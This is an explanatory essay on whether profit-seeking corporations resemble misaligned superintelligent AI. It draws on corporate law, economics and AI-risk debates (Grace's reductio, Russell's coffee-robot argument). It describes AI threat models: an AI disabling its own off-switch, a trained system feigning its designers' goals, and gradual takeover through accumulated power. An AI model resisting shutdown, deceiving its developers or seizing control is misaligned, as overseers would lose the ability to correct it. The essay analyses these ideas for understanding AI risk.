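# Corporations as existing misaligned superintelligences, and the limits of the analogy

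## What the comparison says and the three conclusions drawn from it

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that profit-seeking corporations are already powerful artificial agents whose goals differ from humanity's. A large company can do things that no single person could, and it pursues profit, which only partly overlaps with human welfare. Researchers who worry about advanced AI describe a similar machine, one that is very capable and aimed at something other than what people want.

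People who accept this resemblance draw incompatible lessons from it. Some conclude that companies deserve the alarm now directed at AI. Others reply that life among companies has gone rather well, so life with a misaligned AI might too. Still others study the laws that restrain companies for ideas about how to restrain AI. Judging any of these arguments requires some understanding of what a corporation is and of a few terms that AI researchers use in special senses.

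### What a corporation is

*Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), by the science fiction writer Charles Stross, quotes a definition of the corporation by Stewart Kyd, who published the first English treatise on corporate law in 1793 and 1794. Kyd defined a corporation as "a collection of many individuals united into one body", which has "perpetual succession under an artificial form" and can act in several respects as an individual. It can hold and transfer property, take on obligations, and sue and be sued.

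Lawyers call that capacity separate personality. When a company rents an office, the tenant is the company, not the manager who signed the lease. Perpetual succession means that the company remains the same legal body while its members change, so the lease still binds it even if every shareholder sells and every employee retires. "Perpetual" means only that the law sets no end date; firms often fail or merge. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, grants perpetual succession to every corporation unless its founding certificate states a limit, under section 122 of the Delaware Code.

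In Kyd's day incorporation was a privilege. A British company needed a royal charter or its own Act of Parliament, and only about a hundred obtained either between 1801 and 1844. American states also passed a separate statute for each company, as Open Casebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law* recounts. In England, Wales and Ireland, the Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 let promoters form a company by registering it, which cost £5 for provisional registration and another £5 to complete it. (Stross gives 1844 as the latest possible date for the invention of artificial intelligence.) Shareholders still had unlimited liability for the company's losses. The Limited Liability Act of 1855 offered them protection, and a shareholder in a limited company now normally risks only the money paid in or promised. People can therefore own part of a very powerful actor without being liable for everything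 it does.

A corporation acts only through people. Shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints officers such as the chief executive, and the officers sign contracts and give orders in the company's name. Most disputes over the comparison eventually involve this fact.

The law is less definite about what a corporation is for. Founders in Delaware must state a purpose, but section 102 of the Delaware Code lets them write that the company will engage in "any lawful act or activity". This wording allows a company to pursue profit but doesn't require it to. If firms seek profit, the pressure to do so must come from shareholders, from the way judges interpret directors' duties, or from markets in which a firm without revenue does not last.

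### The vocabulary of AI risk

An optimizer is a system whose behaviour is steered, by design or selection, towards high values of some measure, such as profit. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives three examples in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018): evolution optimizes for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money and politics for electability. Evolution has no intentions, so calling something an optimizer does not imply that it has a mind.

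A system is misaligned if its goal differs from what the people it affects, or the people in charge of it, want. These two groups can want different things. For example, a cigarette company that does exactly what its shareholders ask is aligned with them but misaligned with the customers whose lungs its products damage.

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds. A speed superintelligence thinks as people do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects, and a quality superintelligence thinks better than any human can. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, corporations come closest to the collective kind, but Bostrom reserves that term for systems much more powerful than any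 existing human group.

The paperclip maximizer is the standard illustration of how such a system could go wrong. In Stross's version, it is an AI whose only priority is making paperclips. It can improve itself but cannot change its goal, and it eventually turns all the metal in the solar system into paperclips. It kills people without malice, as a side effect of pursuing a silly goal competently.

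Anyone who calls a corporation a "misaligned superintelligence" is thus making two claims, one about its goals and one about its ability. A corporation could easily have misaligned goals without being superintelligent, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for both.

### Where the comparison came from

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, came close to this comparison in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He described cybernetics in *God and Golem, Inc.* as "the study of control and communication in machines and living beings", and someone who thinks in those terms has little reason to see an office and an engine as different in kind. Wiener argued that an organization that uses people as cogs is a machine. His complaint in the 1950 book was chiefly about what such organizations do to the people inside them. Later writers have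 worried more about the goals these organizations pursue.

Tim Maly's 2013 piece in Quiet Babylon, *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, centres the comparison on goals. Maly had been reading a discussion of human extinction in which designers give an AI a goal that is close to helping people but not identical to it. The AI behaves well until it is strong enough to do otherwise. He suggested that the private pursuit of profit might have followed the same course, staying close to improving human lives for a long time and then drifting away. He attached "about a million caveats", many about colonialism and racism, which make any tally of what profit has done for people hard to defend. A forum post, *The UFAI among us* (the initials stand for "unfriendly AI"), approaches the idea from engineering. It describes an AI that delegates parts of its tasks to humans, and says that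 most readers probably already belong to one.

The comparison reached a much larger public in the last two weeks of December 2017. On the 18th, BuzzFeed published an essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), which argues that technologists who fear a ruthless AI are describing their own companies. Days later, Stross told the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig, that corporations are "very old, very slow AIs". By the 29th, Boing Boing (2017) had covered the talk in a post whose writer said he shared Stross's view.

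Alexander's January 2018 post was a reply to Chiang. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an undated entry on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, examines firms' abilities one at a time and finds them strongly superhuman only at work that many people can do in parallel. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, addressed similar questions in a 2018 video and sorted the conclusions that people reach. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace cited the record of corporations as one reason to doubt the case for AI catastrophe.

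A more recent restatement leads to the opposite conclusion. On this view, every large company proves that something can be more capable than any individual and not aligned with human well-being. The examples include Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and Purdue Pharma's silence about how addictive OxyContin was.

### Three conclusions and what each one needs

Miles observed that people who accept the comparison tend to divide along political lines. Some say that corporations threaten human values just as a misaligned superintelligence would, and need much tighter control or even abolition. Others say that corporations have helped make humanity enormously richer while doing modest harm, so if this is what misaligned superintelligence looks like, nobody should worry about AI. A third group says that society has developed ways of keeping corporations useful and more or less in check, and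 that we may learn from these how to control an AI. These are separate inferences, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Supporters of tighter control over firms have to show that profit-seeking does serious damage and that present law allows too much of it. They need no premise about AI, so someone who thought superintelligence impossible could join them. Chiang, who considers the notion poorly defined, nearly fits that description. The machine in the story makes the complaint vivid but isn't needed to support it. The argument becomes harder to defend when "firms are dangerous" becomes "firms are the real danger", because the second claim ranks two risks and so requires an estimate of both. Arbital calls this move derailing unless the speaker has already argued that superintelligence is harmless or sufficiently improbable.

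Anyone who infers that misaligned AI would be tolerable must assume much more. Firms must really be misaligned, and capable enough to serve as a sample of superintelligence. Their record must be good on balance, and whatever made it good must also apply to AI. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* makes roughly this argument. It describes corporations as "sociopaths" that have done great damage but have also been a great force for good, and concludes that the arrival of autonomous machines need not be the nightmare most people imagine.

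The premises conflict, because the more benign firms look, the less they resemble misaligned systems. And if their record is good because regulators, courts and rivals held them back, it shows only that people can live with an optimizer under restraint, which is a reason to look for restraints, not to relax. Arbital classifies the inference as a "harmless supernova fallacy" of the "precedented therefore harmless" variety, which is the mistake of assuming that something is safe because much weaker things of the same kind have existed for a long time.

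Miles set these two camps aside and focused on the people who want to learn from how corporations are controlled. Their conclusion requires that institutions restrain firms tolerably well, that we know something about which institutions are effective, and that there is reason to think the same methods would work on an AI. Fines work on firms because firms hold assets and are run by people who want to keep them, and prison works on managers. Neither obviously works on software, though a duty to keep records and open them to inspectors might. So this conclusion, unlike the other two, can be right about some methods and wrong about others. It is also in tension with the demand for tighter control, since the worse one thinks the law has done at restraining firms, the less one will find to copy, although a list of its failures would also be useful.

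The existence-proof argument is not on Miles's list. It is the reverse of the claim that misaligned AI would be tolerable, and it needs less support when used as a rebuttal. One counterexample is enough to refute the belief that any sufficiently capable system will turn out kind, and a firm can provide it without being superintelligent in every domain. But a counterexample does not show how likely such systems are to be unkind. The restatement also expresses doubt that any superintelligence people build will share most people's values, and a few badly behaved companies are weak evidence for that stronger claim.

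### Three uses of an analogy

A disagreement about what an analogy can do underlies these others. The most modest use of an analogy is to illustrate a mechanism. Alexander uses it this way when he writes that Facebook "knows" people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, because it is made entirely of people who know this, yet has no incentive to act on the knowledge. This gives readers who found it odd that a very clever machine could understand human values and ignore them a familiar case of something similar. Estimating how often this would happen in AI requires other evidence.

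An analogy can also serve as a precedent for a prediction. Stross asks what the history of the company suggests about how AI is likely to behave. He means fairly ordinary AI; he saw little sign that human-like, self-directed machines were coming, and he dismissed the idea of a technological singularity, a runaway self-improvement of machines. A precedent supports a prediction only to the extent that the same causes operate in both cases. Companies lobby because their revenue depends on rules that lobbying can change, and an AI whose goal depended on rules it could influence would have the same reason to try. Companies also respond slowly, but that is because people have to read memos and hold meetings, which software doesn't need to do. The same precedent can therefore be a fair guide to an AI's motives but a poor guide to its speed.

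The most ambitious use of the comparison treats the resemblance as evidence that the risk from superintelligent AI is unreal. Chiang makes an argument of this kind in his essay. He grants that the fears are probably sincere, and attributes them to an industry that cannot conceive of moderation, in which Silicon Valley's capitalists have made "a devil in their own image". Alexander replies in a Slate Star Codex post that stars resemble fusion power plants because they share a mechanism, yet nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will therefore never build one. If anything, the example of fusion in stars makes a future fusion plant easier to believe in.

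Alexander also disputes the history. The theory came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and technology billionaires took it up later, so their psychology cannot explain its origin. Even if its origin were disreputable, the theory could still be true.

Several readers thought this unfair to Chiang. One argued under the post that the essay is really about capitalism, which Chiang considers dangerous for the reasons billionaires give for fearing AI. On this reading, the parallel counts against the danger of AI only if capitalism is harmless, and Chiang believes the opposite. The reader seems right about most of the essay, which belongs with the calls for tighter control of firms. But Chiang also writes that the fears need not reflect a real threat, and Alexander's objection to that narrower claim stands.

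For all three uses, Arbital's entry recommends asking which specific properties of an advanced agent corporations fully have, and which of those the argument depends on. It warns against two mistakes. The first is the continuum fallacy, which here means concluding that a clever organization and a superintelligence are the same sort of thing because no sharp line separates them. The second is calling an untypical case a "superintelligence" and then assuming that everything true of a typical one is true of it.

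## The case that firms are already misaligned optimizers

Delaware's statute allows a company to pursue profit but doesn't require it to. Stross thinks companies end up pursuing it anyway, whatever their founders intended. A carmaker's overt goal is to make cars and a brewery's is to make beer, but both share the implicit goal of generating revenue, because a company that makes no money either goes bust or gets bought by a bigger one. Writers on AI risk call this pattern instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals tend to adopt the same intermediate ones, since money and power help achieve almost any goal.

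Stross describes revenue both as a company's hidden paperclip goal and as something like breathing, and these are different claims. The paperclip maximizer makes paperclips for their own sake and without limit, whereas mammals breathe only as much as they need. If revenue is like breath, a firm needs enough of it to survive and can devote the rest of its effort to something else, such as making good beer. Calling firms optimizers therefore requires some pressure that pushes them to seek more revenue than they need. Stross settles on a looser picture, in which a company pursues profit, expansion, its overt goal and the wishes of whoever is in charge, all at once.

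Maly suggests in Quiet Babylon that profit drifted away from human benefit, and he offers a reason why the trouble might have taken so long to show. At first, firms increased their profits by creating new products and improving customers' lives, which he grants added a lot of value to the world. Then they became strong enough to reshape the world to suit themselves, and that turned out to be profitable too. On this account, firms always had the same goal but gained more power to pursue it. Maly doesn't date or measure the change, and he says he threw the thoughts together hastily, so his post is better read as a proposed mechanism than as history.

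Chiang is more interested in insight, which psychologists define as a person's recognition of their own condition. Elon Musk had described an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang found it odd that such a clever machine would never ask whether this was a good idea, then decided that companies behave the same way. In his view, the people who run them are presumably capable of insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it, and they learn to replace their own idea of what is good with whatever the market decides. He wants companies to "wake up" and see that a larger market share isn't a good enough reason to ignore everything else, though he doesn't propose abolishing capitalism.

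A company might not be able to put other goals ahead of profit. In the comments on *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong*, the economist Joshua Gans's Digitopoly reply to Chiang's essay, one reader warned the heads of large technology companies, "Choose to become a philanthropist and you will simply be replaced."

### Where the pressure for profit comes from

Armen Alchian gave the classic account of that kind of replacement in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He asked what economists could still predict about firms if managers had no idea how their choices would turn out. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Before long the only cars still moving are on that road, and an observer could have predicted this without assuming that any driver had foresight. Firms need profit as the cars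 need petrol, so those that cover their costs survive. Other firms copy them, and the survivors come to look as if someone had designed them to make money.

Alchian argued that a firm needs positive profits to survive, but not the largest profits possible. Where competition is fierce, the two are nearly the same, but a secure monopoly can waste money for years. This is a problem for Chiang, whose main worry is the market dominance of Google, Facebook and Amazon. These companies face the least selection pressure, so if they chase profit relentlessly, something else must be driving them.

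Pay may help explain why the people who run firms don't restrain them. O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, points out that companies pay executives, board members and other key employees in stock options, which let the holder buy shares later at a fixed price and so become more valuable as the share price rises. The people who are supposed to restrain the firm thus have the same "reward function" as the firm. Shareholders like options because they ease a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interests when theirs differ and you can't watch everything they do. But those differences include a manager's scruples about customers or neighbours, which options are likely to weaken. O'Reilly thinks firms should treat money as a driver treats fuel, as something to monitor but not the purpose of the trip.

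Corporate law puts less pressure on firms to maximize profit than many people suppose. In 1916 Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends, saying he wanted to spread the benefits of his business more widely by expanding production and cutting car prices. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, and ordered the company to pay about $19 million in dividends. But the court refused to block Ford's expansion plans, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

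Lawyers call that deference the business judgment rule. If directors had no personal stake in a decision, informed themselves and acted in good faith, the court presumes they were serving the company and doesn't ask whether they chose wisely. A board that pays more than the going wage, or installs cleaner equipment than the law requires, can argue that loyal staff or a good reputation will pay off eventually, and a shareholder who disagrees will rarely win.

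Directors can face legal trouble when they openly renounce profit. The two men who controlled Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, ran it largely as a community service and charged for few listings. eBay owned 28 per cent of the company. To protect the site's culture, the two men adopted a "poison pill", a plan that would dilute eBay's stake if it bought more shares. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down the plan but did not order Craigslist to charge for more listings. He held that directors of a for-profit company may not use a poison pill to defend a strategy that openly rejects making money for stockholders.

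Stross agrees with the writer Cory Doctorow that the supposed duty to put profit above all else is a "lie", and these cases mostly support them. A board can do a great deal of good at its shareholders' expense if it can argue that its decisions serve the company's long-run value. If few boards do, competition, pay or the shareholders' power to replace them is a more likely reason than fear of the courts.

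### When profit and welfare diverge

Pressure towards profit is harmless as long as what raises profit also raises welfare. Suppose a factory sells a chemical for $100 a tonne, in a market so large that the factory's output doesn't affect the price. Making q tonnes a day costs 20q + q² dollars, so each extra tonne costs more than the last. Daily profit is 100q − (20q + q²), or 80q − q², which peaks at 40 tonnes.

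Suppose each tonne also does $30 of damage to people downstream. This damage is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction and so does not enter the firm's accounts. Buyers could get the chemical elsewhere at the same price, so the factory's net contribution to welfare is its profit minus the damage, or 50q − q², which peaks at 25 tonnes.

| | 40 tonnes a day | 25 tonnes a day |
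|---|---|---|
| Profit | $1,600 | $1,375 |
| Damage downstream | $1,200 | $750 |
| Net benefit | $400 | $625 |

Cutting output from 40 tonnes to 25 would cost the owners $225 a day and spare the neighbours $450 a day in damage. Output can stay at 40 even if nobody at the factory is malicious or unaware of the damage.

The same arithmetic shows how profit and human benefit could diverge as Maly describes. A firm can serve people well for decades and badly afterwards while pursuing the same goal. With no damage, profit and welfare peak at the same output. If each tonne does h dollars of damage, the output that maximizes welfare falls by h/2 tonnes, and ignoring the damage wastes h²/4 dollars a day. The waste is $1 when the damage is $2 a tonne, but $225 when it is $30. Above $40 a tonne, the factory does more harm than good at the output it has chosen, but its accounts still show the same $1,600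 profit.

Economists usually prescribe a tax equal to the damage. A tax of $30 a tonne would move the most profitable output to 25 tonnes, and the threat of lawsuits might do similar work. (DuPont, which released a toxic chemical from a plant in West Virginia for decades, is a well-known case in which the threat came too late.)

### What Exxon knew

Exxon's research on climate change is evidence against the idea that most such damage comes from ignorance and could be cured by better information. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected 32 internal company documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers that Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists had written or co-written. Twelve of these, dating from 1977 to 2003, contained a total of 16 projections of future temperature. Company scientists had built or run the models for 12 of the projections,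 usually with academic partners, and had taken the other four from outside research.

The researchers then compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019. They counted a projection as accurate if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. In the first test, which compared warming over time, 10 of the 16 projections passed. The second test corrected for wrong assumptions about carbon dioxide emissions, which can make even a good climate model's projections inaccurate, and 12 of the 16 passed. Some of the projections were high and low variants from the same graph. When the researchers counted each graph or table only once, 10 of 12 passed the first test and 9 of 12 the second. The headline range of 63 to 83 per cent comes from these results.

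On average, the company's scientists projected 0.20°C of warming per decade. Eighteen academic and government models from about the same period averaged 0.19°C. Supran and colleagues also computed a skill score, on which 100 per cent means a perfect match and zero means the projection did no better than assuming the temperature wouldn't change. The company's projections averaged 67 per cent for warming over time, compared with 69 per cent for the outside models. The projections that NASA's James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

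One of the projections comes from a 1982 briefing, marked as proprietary, that circulated widely among Exxon's management. It implied that 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air would cause about 1.3°C more warming than 450 parts per million. In 2015 Rex Tillerson, ExxonMobil's chief executive, said that nobody really knew how the effects of those two concentrations would differ, because the models were not good enough. A 1988 internal memo had advised the company to emphasize scientific uncertainty in public. Exxon's own scientists reported an error range of about 21 per cent around their projected warming, close to the 16 per cent that independent academics reported, and the Exxon range excluded the possibility of no human-caused warming.

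Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, which is a reason to check their reading of the company's motives, though their temperature comparison uses a standard method that others can repeat. Five of the twelve documents were also published papers, so Exxon did not keep the science secret. The projections' accuracy was measured in 2019, and a manager in 1982 could reasonably have wondered whether they would hold up. None of this explains why the company's public statements contradicted its scientists' conclusions for so long.

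Chiang's diagnosis therefore fits Exxon poorly. The company had insight from its research programme and briefings to its managers, but acting on it would have meant selling less oil. Likewise, in the factory example, even a perfect survey of the river would not change output.

### Managers and the quarterly number

The factory in the example maximizes true profit. Real managers answer to investors who see reported earnings, the accounting profit for a quarter or a year. Reported earnings can rise while the business loses value. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked finance executives what they would do about the difference between reported earnings and true profit. They emailed a questionnaire to 3,174 members of a professional association, handed out paper copies at a conference in New York and received usable answers from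 about 400 firms.

The executives imagined that a quarter was nearly over and earnings seemed likely to miss the target. Eighty per cent said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance. Fifty-five per cent said they would delay a new project, even if doing so sacrificed a little value. Only 8 per cent said they would alter an accounting assumption. Asked separately, 78 per cent said they would give up some economic value for smoother earnings.

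This preference looks perverse, because changing an accounting assumption would not have harmed the business. One finance chief explained that auditors can challenge a firm's accounting but can't readily challenge an ordinary business decision. The survey took place after the Enron fraud, when executives had good reason to avoid anything that looked like manipulating the accounts, or at least to avoid admitting it. Either way, close scrutiny of accounting seems to have made a more damaging way of meeting the target more attractive.

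Pay mattered less than O'Reilly's account suggests. More than three quarters of the executives cited a manager's outside reputation as a reason to hit the target, while far fewer cited bonuses. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one said. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that executives may find it easier to admit to worrying about the share price than about a bonus. Many executives also defended sacrificing value to hit the target. If investors punish a narrow miss severely because they take it as a sign of deeper trouble, a small sacrifice of value may be an honest manager's best choice.

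The survey's response rate was only about 10 per cent, and the answers record what people said they would do. Both are reasons to be wary of a later article by the same researchers, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006), which claimed that companies striving to hit earnings targets destroy more value than recent high-profile frauds had. The survey supports the more modest conclusion that many managers regard sacrificing value to hit these targets as routine and aren't embarrassed to say so.

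This evidence shows a second misalignment, between managers and the shareholders they work for, in addition to the one between the firm and everybody else. But it also counts against the view that firms are optimizers, because it shows them failing to maximize long-run profit. Other evidence that firms miss easy profits points the same way. People who call firms optimizers can accept this if they give up the idea that firms always optimize for profit. A listed company often optimizes for whichever number investors are watching.

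### Changing the rules

In all these cases the firm optimizes within the rules it is given. But Stross notes that companies sometimes "manipulate the regulatory environment" so that they make money regardless of how well they serve their overt goal. In optimization terms, a firm maximizes profit subject to constraints, and lobbying turns a constraint into another variable it can adjust.

The factory's owners would have good reason to try to block the $30 tax. With the tax, they would make 25 tonnes a day and keep $625. Without it they earn $1,600, so blocking it is worth up to $975 a day to them. The tax would make society as a whole, including the treasury that collects it, only $225 a day better off. The owners could therefore rationally spend more than four times that amount to prevent it. The households downstream would save $450 a day between them, but if there are thousands of them,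 few would find it worth travelling to the capital to support the tax.

Stross's main example is the automobile. Mass motoring needs filling stations, pipelines and access to oil-bearing land, which in his telling leads to an occupying army in Iraq and a client dictatorship in Saudi Arabia. It also brings jaywalking laws and sprawling suburbs, which are bad for buses and trams because those work best in dense cities. Companies pay lobbyists to get favourable laws, and pay bribes when they can get away with it. In 1960s Britain, the transport minister Ernest Marples oversaw the closure of many branch railways during a surge in road building, while making a considerable fortune from shares in a motorway construction company. Stross cites a World Health Organization figure of about 1.25 million road deaths a year, which he counts as a side effect of the effort to sell cars.

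The example shows how widely an industry's interests can spread, but it is weaker as evidence of deliberate steering. Marples's shares gave him a glaring conflict of interest, but the branch lines might have closed under another minister too. Stross also lists drink-driving laws, which look more like a restraint on motorists than a favour to carmakers. He concedes that the car industry alone isn't a pure paperclip maximizer. What he calls a paperclip-maximizing ecosystem takes shape only when oil, road construction and insurance are added, and the agent is then no longer a firm. He also credits regulation with seat belts, crumple zones and cleaner exhausts, which all arrived despite the lobbying.

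O'Reilly gives the example of Purdue Pharma, which successfully lobbied regulators to limit the risk warnings planned for doctors who prescribed OxyContin, its opioid painkiller. This loosened a constraint on the company's sales. Purdue was eventually punished, but by then most of the damage had been done.

### Replies to Chiang

Joshua Gans, who admires Chiang's fiction, thought the essay an "incoherent mess". He accepts that the large technology companies have power and says Google and Facebook surely meet the traditional criteria for monopoly in their main markets. But he thinks this status attracts antitrust scrutiny, which forces them to hold back, whereas Chiang claimed they escape such scrutiny. He also rejects as plain wrong the claim that a business can hardly operate online without Google.

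Gans's best point concerns Facebook. Chiang had asked why it offered no paid version without ads, and concluded that the company's real goal was to show people ads. Gans has a more ordinary explanation. Facebook presumably believed that advertisers would pay more to show ads than users would pay to avoid them, which suggests that users don't find the ads very annoying. Gans argues that a company making this trade-off has found a balance and isn't single-mindedly pursuing advertising.

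This corrects Chiang about which goal Facebook has, but it doesn't show that the goal is good. If Facebook sells advertisements because they bring in more than subscriptions would, it is acting as a profit maximizer. The price users would pay to avoid advertisements also leaves out the business's effects on third parties. Gans's claim about antitrust is the more serious challenge, because a firm that restrains itself for fear of regulators may do little damage however bad its goal is. He says he is convinced of the claim but gives no evidence for it in the post.

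Alexander's objection about stars and fusion plants does not affect the case against firms, because it disputes only whether their resemblance to AI shows that AI is harmless. In Slate Star Codex he adds that people tend to look for resemblances and can always find some. For example, Hollywood celebrities warn about global warming, and Hollywood has a sexual harassment problem, but nobody would infer that global warming is a projection of the celebrities' guilt.

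Among the readers who answered that Chiang was really writing about capitalism, one suggested worrying about both capitalism and AI. Another argued that the two dangers are connected, because the most likely builders of a powerful AI are companies that put money first, so an economy less focused on profit would also reduce the danger from AI. O'Reilly similarly says that AI systems will inherit the objectives of the corporations that make them. That assumes a company can reliably give a system the goal it intends, which alignment researchers doubt. A company's pursuit of revenue seems more likely to affect how soon it releases a system and how much testing it does beforehand.

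Other commenters asked why anyone should single out corporations. One wrote that every economic system produces perverse incentives, and that systems relying more on state force probably produce worse ones. Alexander's list of optimizers includes politics. A state-owned factory with a production quota would pollute the river as readily as the one in the example, and its managers might pursue the quota as finance chiefs pursue earnings. This objection weakens the case for blaming profit in particular, but not the claim that firms are misaligned. A critic who blames profit has to show that it departs further from human welfare than the votes or quotas that would replace it.

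## The case that living with firms shows we could live with misaligned AI

People have lived with registered companies for nearly two centuries. If those companies are misaligned optimizers, humanity has survived them so far, and many people are glad they exist. Katja Grace, who made the most careful argument from this fact, points out that the usual reasoning about AI, applied to corporations, predicts a catastrophe that has not happened. She doesn't claim that misaligned AI would be pleasant to live with.

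### Grace's substitution

Grace starts from what she takes to be the standard case for existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. First, if people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed, because such systems are economically valuable. Second, their goals will probably be so bad that achieving them would produce a world worth about as much to humans as an empty universe. Third, if most of these goal-directed systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems will be able to take control of it, either through rapid self-improvement or by slowly gathering money and power.

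The second step needs the most support. Nobody knows how to specify human goals, and under instrumental convergence, an agent with almost any other goal has some reason to want control of everything. A goal such as maximizing a company's revenue can also be useful at first and become deadly once the AI has gained enough influence. This is a more extreme version of the drift that Maly described.

Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" throughout the argument. Corporations pursue goals, because that is what makes them valuable. Their goals differ from humanity's, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones. They are more capable than individuals and can use their advantage to gather more power. By the same three steps, we should expect corporations to take over the future and ruin it. Grace agrees that the argument points to real problems with corporations, "but we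 do not generally consider such issues existentially deadly".

This argument is a reductio ad absurdum, which discredits a line of reasoning by drawing a false conclusion from it. Anyone who rejects the conclusion about corporations has to say which step fails for corporations and explain why it holds for AI.

Grace admits that "a couple of pieces don't carry over", though she doesn't say which and thinks they aren't essential. The obvious candidates are two supporting reasons about machine learning, in which engineers adjust a system automatically until its outputs score well. The first is that training may produce goal-directed systems by accident. Losing this reason hardly matters, because corporations have goals anyway. The second is that training may leave a system with goals other than the intended ones, and losing this matters more. A finance chief who cuts research to meet an earnings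 target departs from the owners' goal in a familiar and limited way. But Grace herself mentions that a trained system might understand its situation and pretend to share its designers' goal while having an entirely different one. Someone who fears AI mainly for that reason can accept everything she says about corporations and remain just as worried.

### The missing premises

Grace lists three reasons that may explain why corporations don't destroy the world: they are made of humans, who can rein them in somewhat; they are not smart enough; and they are not coherent enough, meaning they don't consistently pursue a single goal. She doesn't dispute any of these. But if they explain why people survive corporations, anyone making the argument about AI has to mention them and show that AI will be different.

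Suppose someone argues that tigers are dangerous because they have claws, eat meat and don't much care about people. House cats also fit that description, yet people live with them safely. This shows that the argument left out size, but it doesn't show that tigers are safe. Grace's conclusion is similarly restrained. She guesses that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, and says only that she doesn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

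One reader thought the exercise unfair because Grace had written the outline herself and other people had discussed the missing conditions at length. That may be so, but the reader is then accepting that the conditions are needed. The outline also includes one of them already, since its third step requires systems capable of taking control. The comparison with firms therefore depends heavily on what "superhuman" means. Grace defines it as somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and a large firm arguably meets that definition. If it means able to outwit all of humanity together, firms no longer qualify and the comparison fails. Her reductio is therefore strongest against people who expect disaster soon after AI overtakes the best human.

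Two alignment researchers who answered Grace dropped the fixed bar. They argued that people will keep building more capable systems because some of their goals, such as preventing all disease, are very hard to achieve. Competition makes other goals harder over time. A campaign that uses AI to place advertisements, for example, needs a better AI once its opponent has one too. Eventually, on this view, some systems will be able to disempower humanity. Corporations have no clear way to reach that point, because each contains a small fraction of humanity, its members only partly share its goals, and coordinating them is expensive. Grace's demand was reasonable, and her critics could meet it with premises taken roughly from her own list.

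A reader challenged those premises in the comments, arguing that the ability needed to take over the world changes over time. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, and a far smaller modern force could probably defeat that empire, yet no modern soldier could seize even a small city alone. Likewise, people may get better at controlling AI as they gain experience with it, and some AI systems may help to restrain others. An AI might then do best by working for the humans who own most of the property. The researchers conceded that they had not fully defended their premises and that their reply had not dealt with this objection well.

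They offered two reasons to worry anyway. AI might improve too fast for anyone to adapt, or AI systems might never visibly break the law while humans, who would still legally own the whole economy, find it harder and harder to get what they want from it. The reader answered that people already live among corporations and states that are smarter than they are. He sometimes buys a dud because of clever marketing, but he would still rather live in a modern economy than in the Stone Age.

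One of the researchers suggested that as systems get better at pursuing an imperfect goal, the benefits might follow an inverted U, rising at first and then falling. Take the chemical factory, where each tonne does $30 of damage. An owner who manages to make only 20 tonnes a day earns $1,200 and leaves society $600 better off. A more skilful owner finds the most profitable output, 40 tonnes, and earns $1,600 but leaves society only $400 better off. Someone who watched the first owner improve from 5 tonnes to 20 would have seen profit and welfare rise together, and might have expected that to continue. The good record of firms could be misleading in the same way if it comes from the rising part of the curve.

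Another alignment researcher replied that humans can't be stacked into superintelligent corporations, but that if they could, he would certainly want someone to give those corporations human values. Firms' abilities do seem to fall well short of superintelligence. His second claim undermines the reductio, because the conclusion that corporations might ruin the future no longer sounds silly if they really are superintelligent.

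A few readers went further and argued that the conclusion may be true even of today's corporations, because corporations are building advanced AI. If AI destroys humanity, they said, the warning about corporations will have come true. That is a good reason to care how AI companies behave, but it is a circular reply to Grace because it works only if the disputed argument is right about how dangerous AI is.

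### LeCun's appeal to law

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, explained what he thinks keeps corporations tolerable in a public exchange from about 2019, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had published an article arguing that intelligence doesn't by itself create a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, answered with a toy model. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even if the robot has no desire for power.

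LeCun thought only a very stupid designer would build a powerful machine with such a goal and no safeguards. He also said people have been correcting misaligned values for millennia. They teach children how to behave and pass laws that give adults a reason not to steal. Laws do the same for "super-human and super-intelligent entities, such as corporations and governments". AI should be much easier to control than any of these, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas a law can only penalize some actions.

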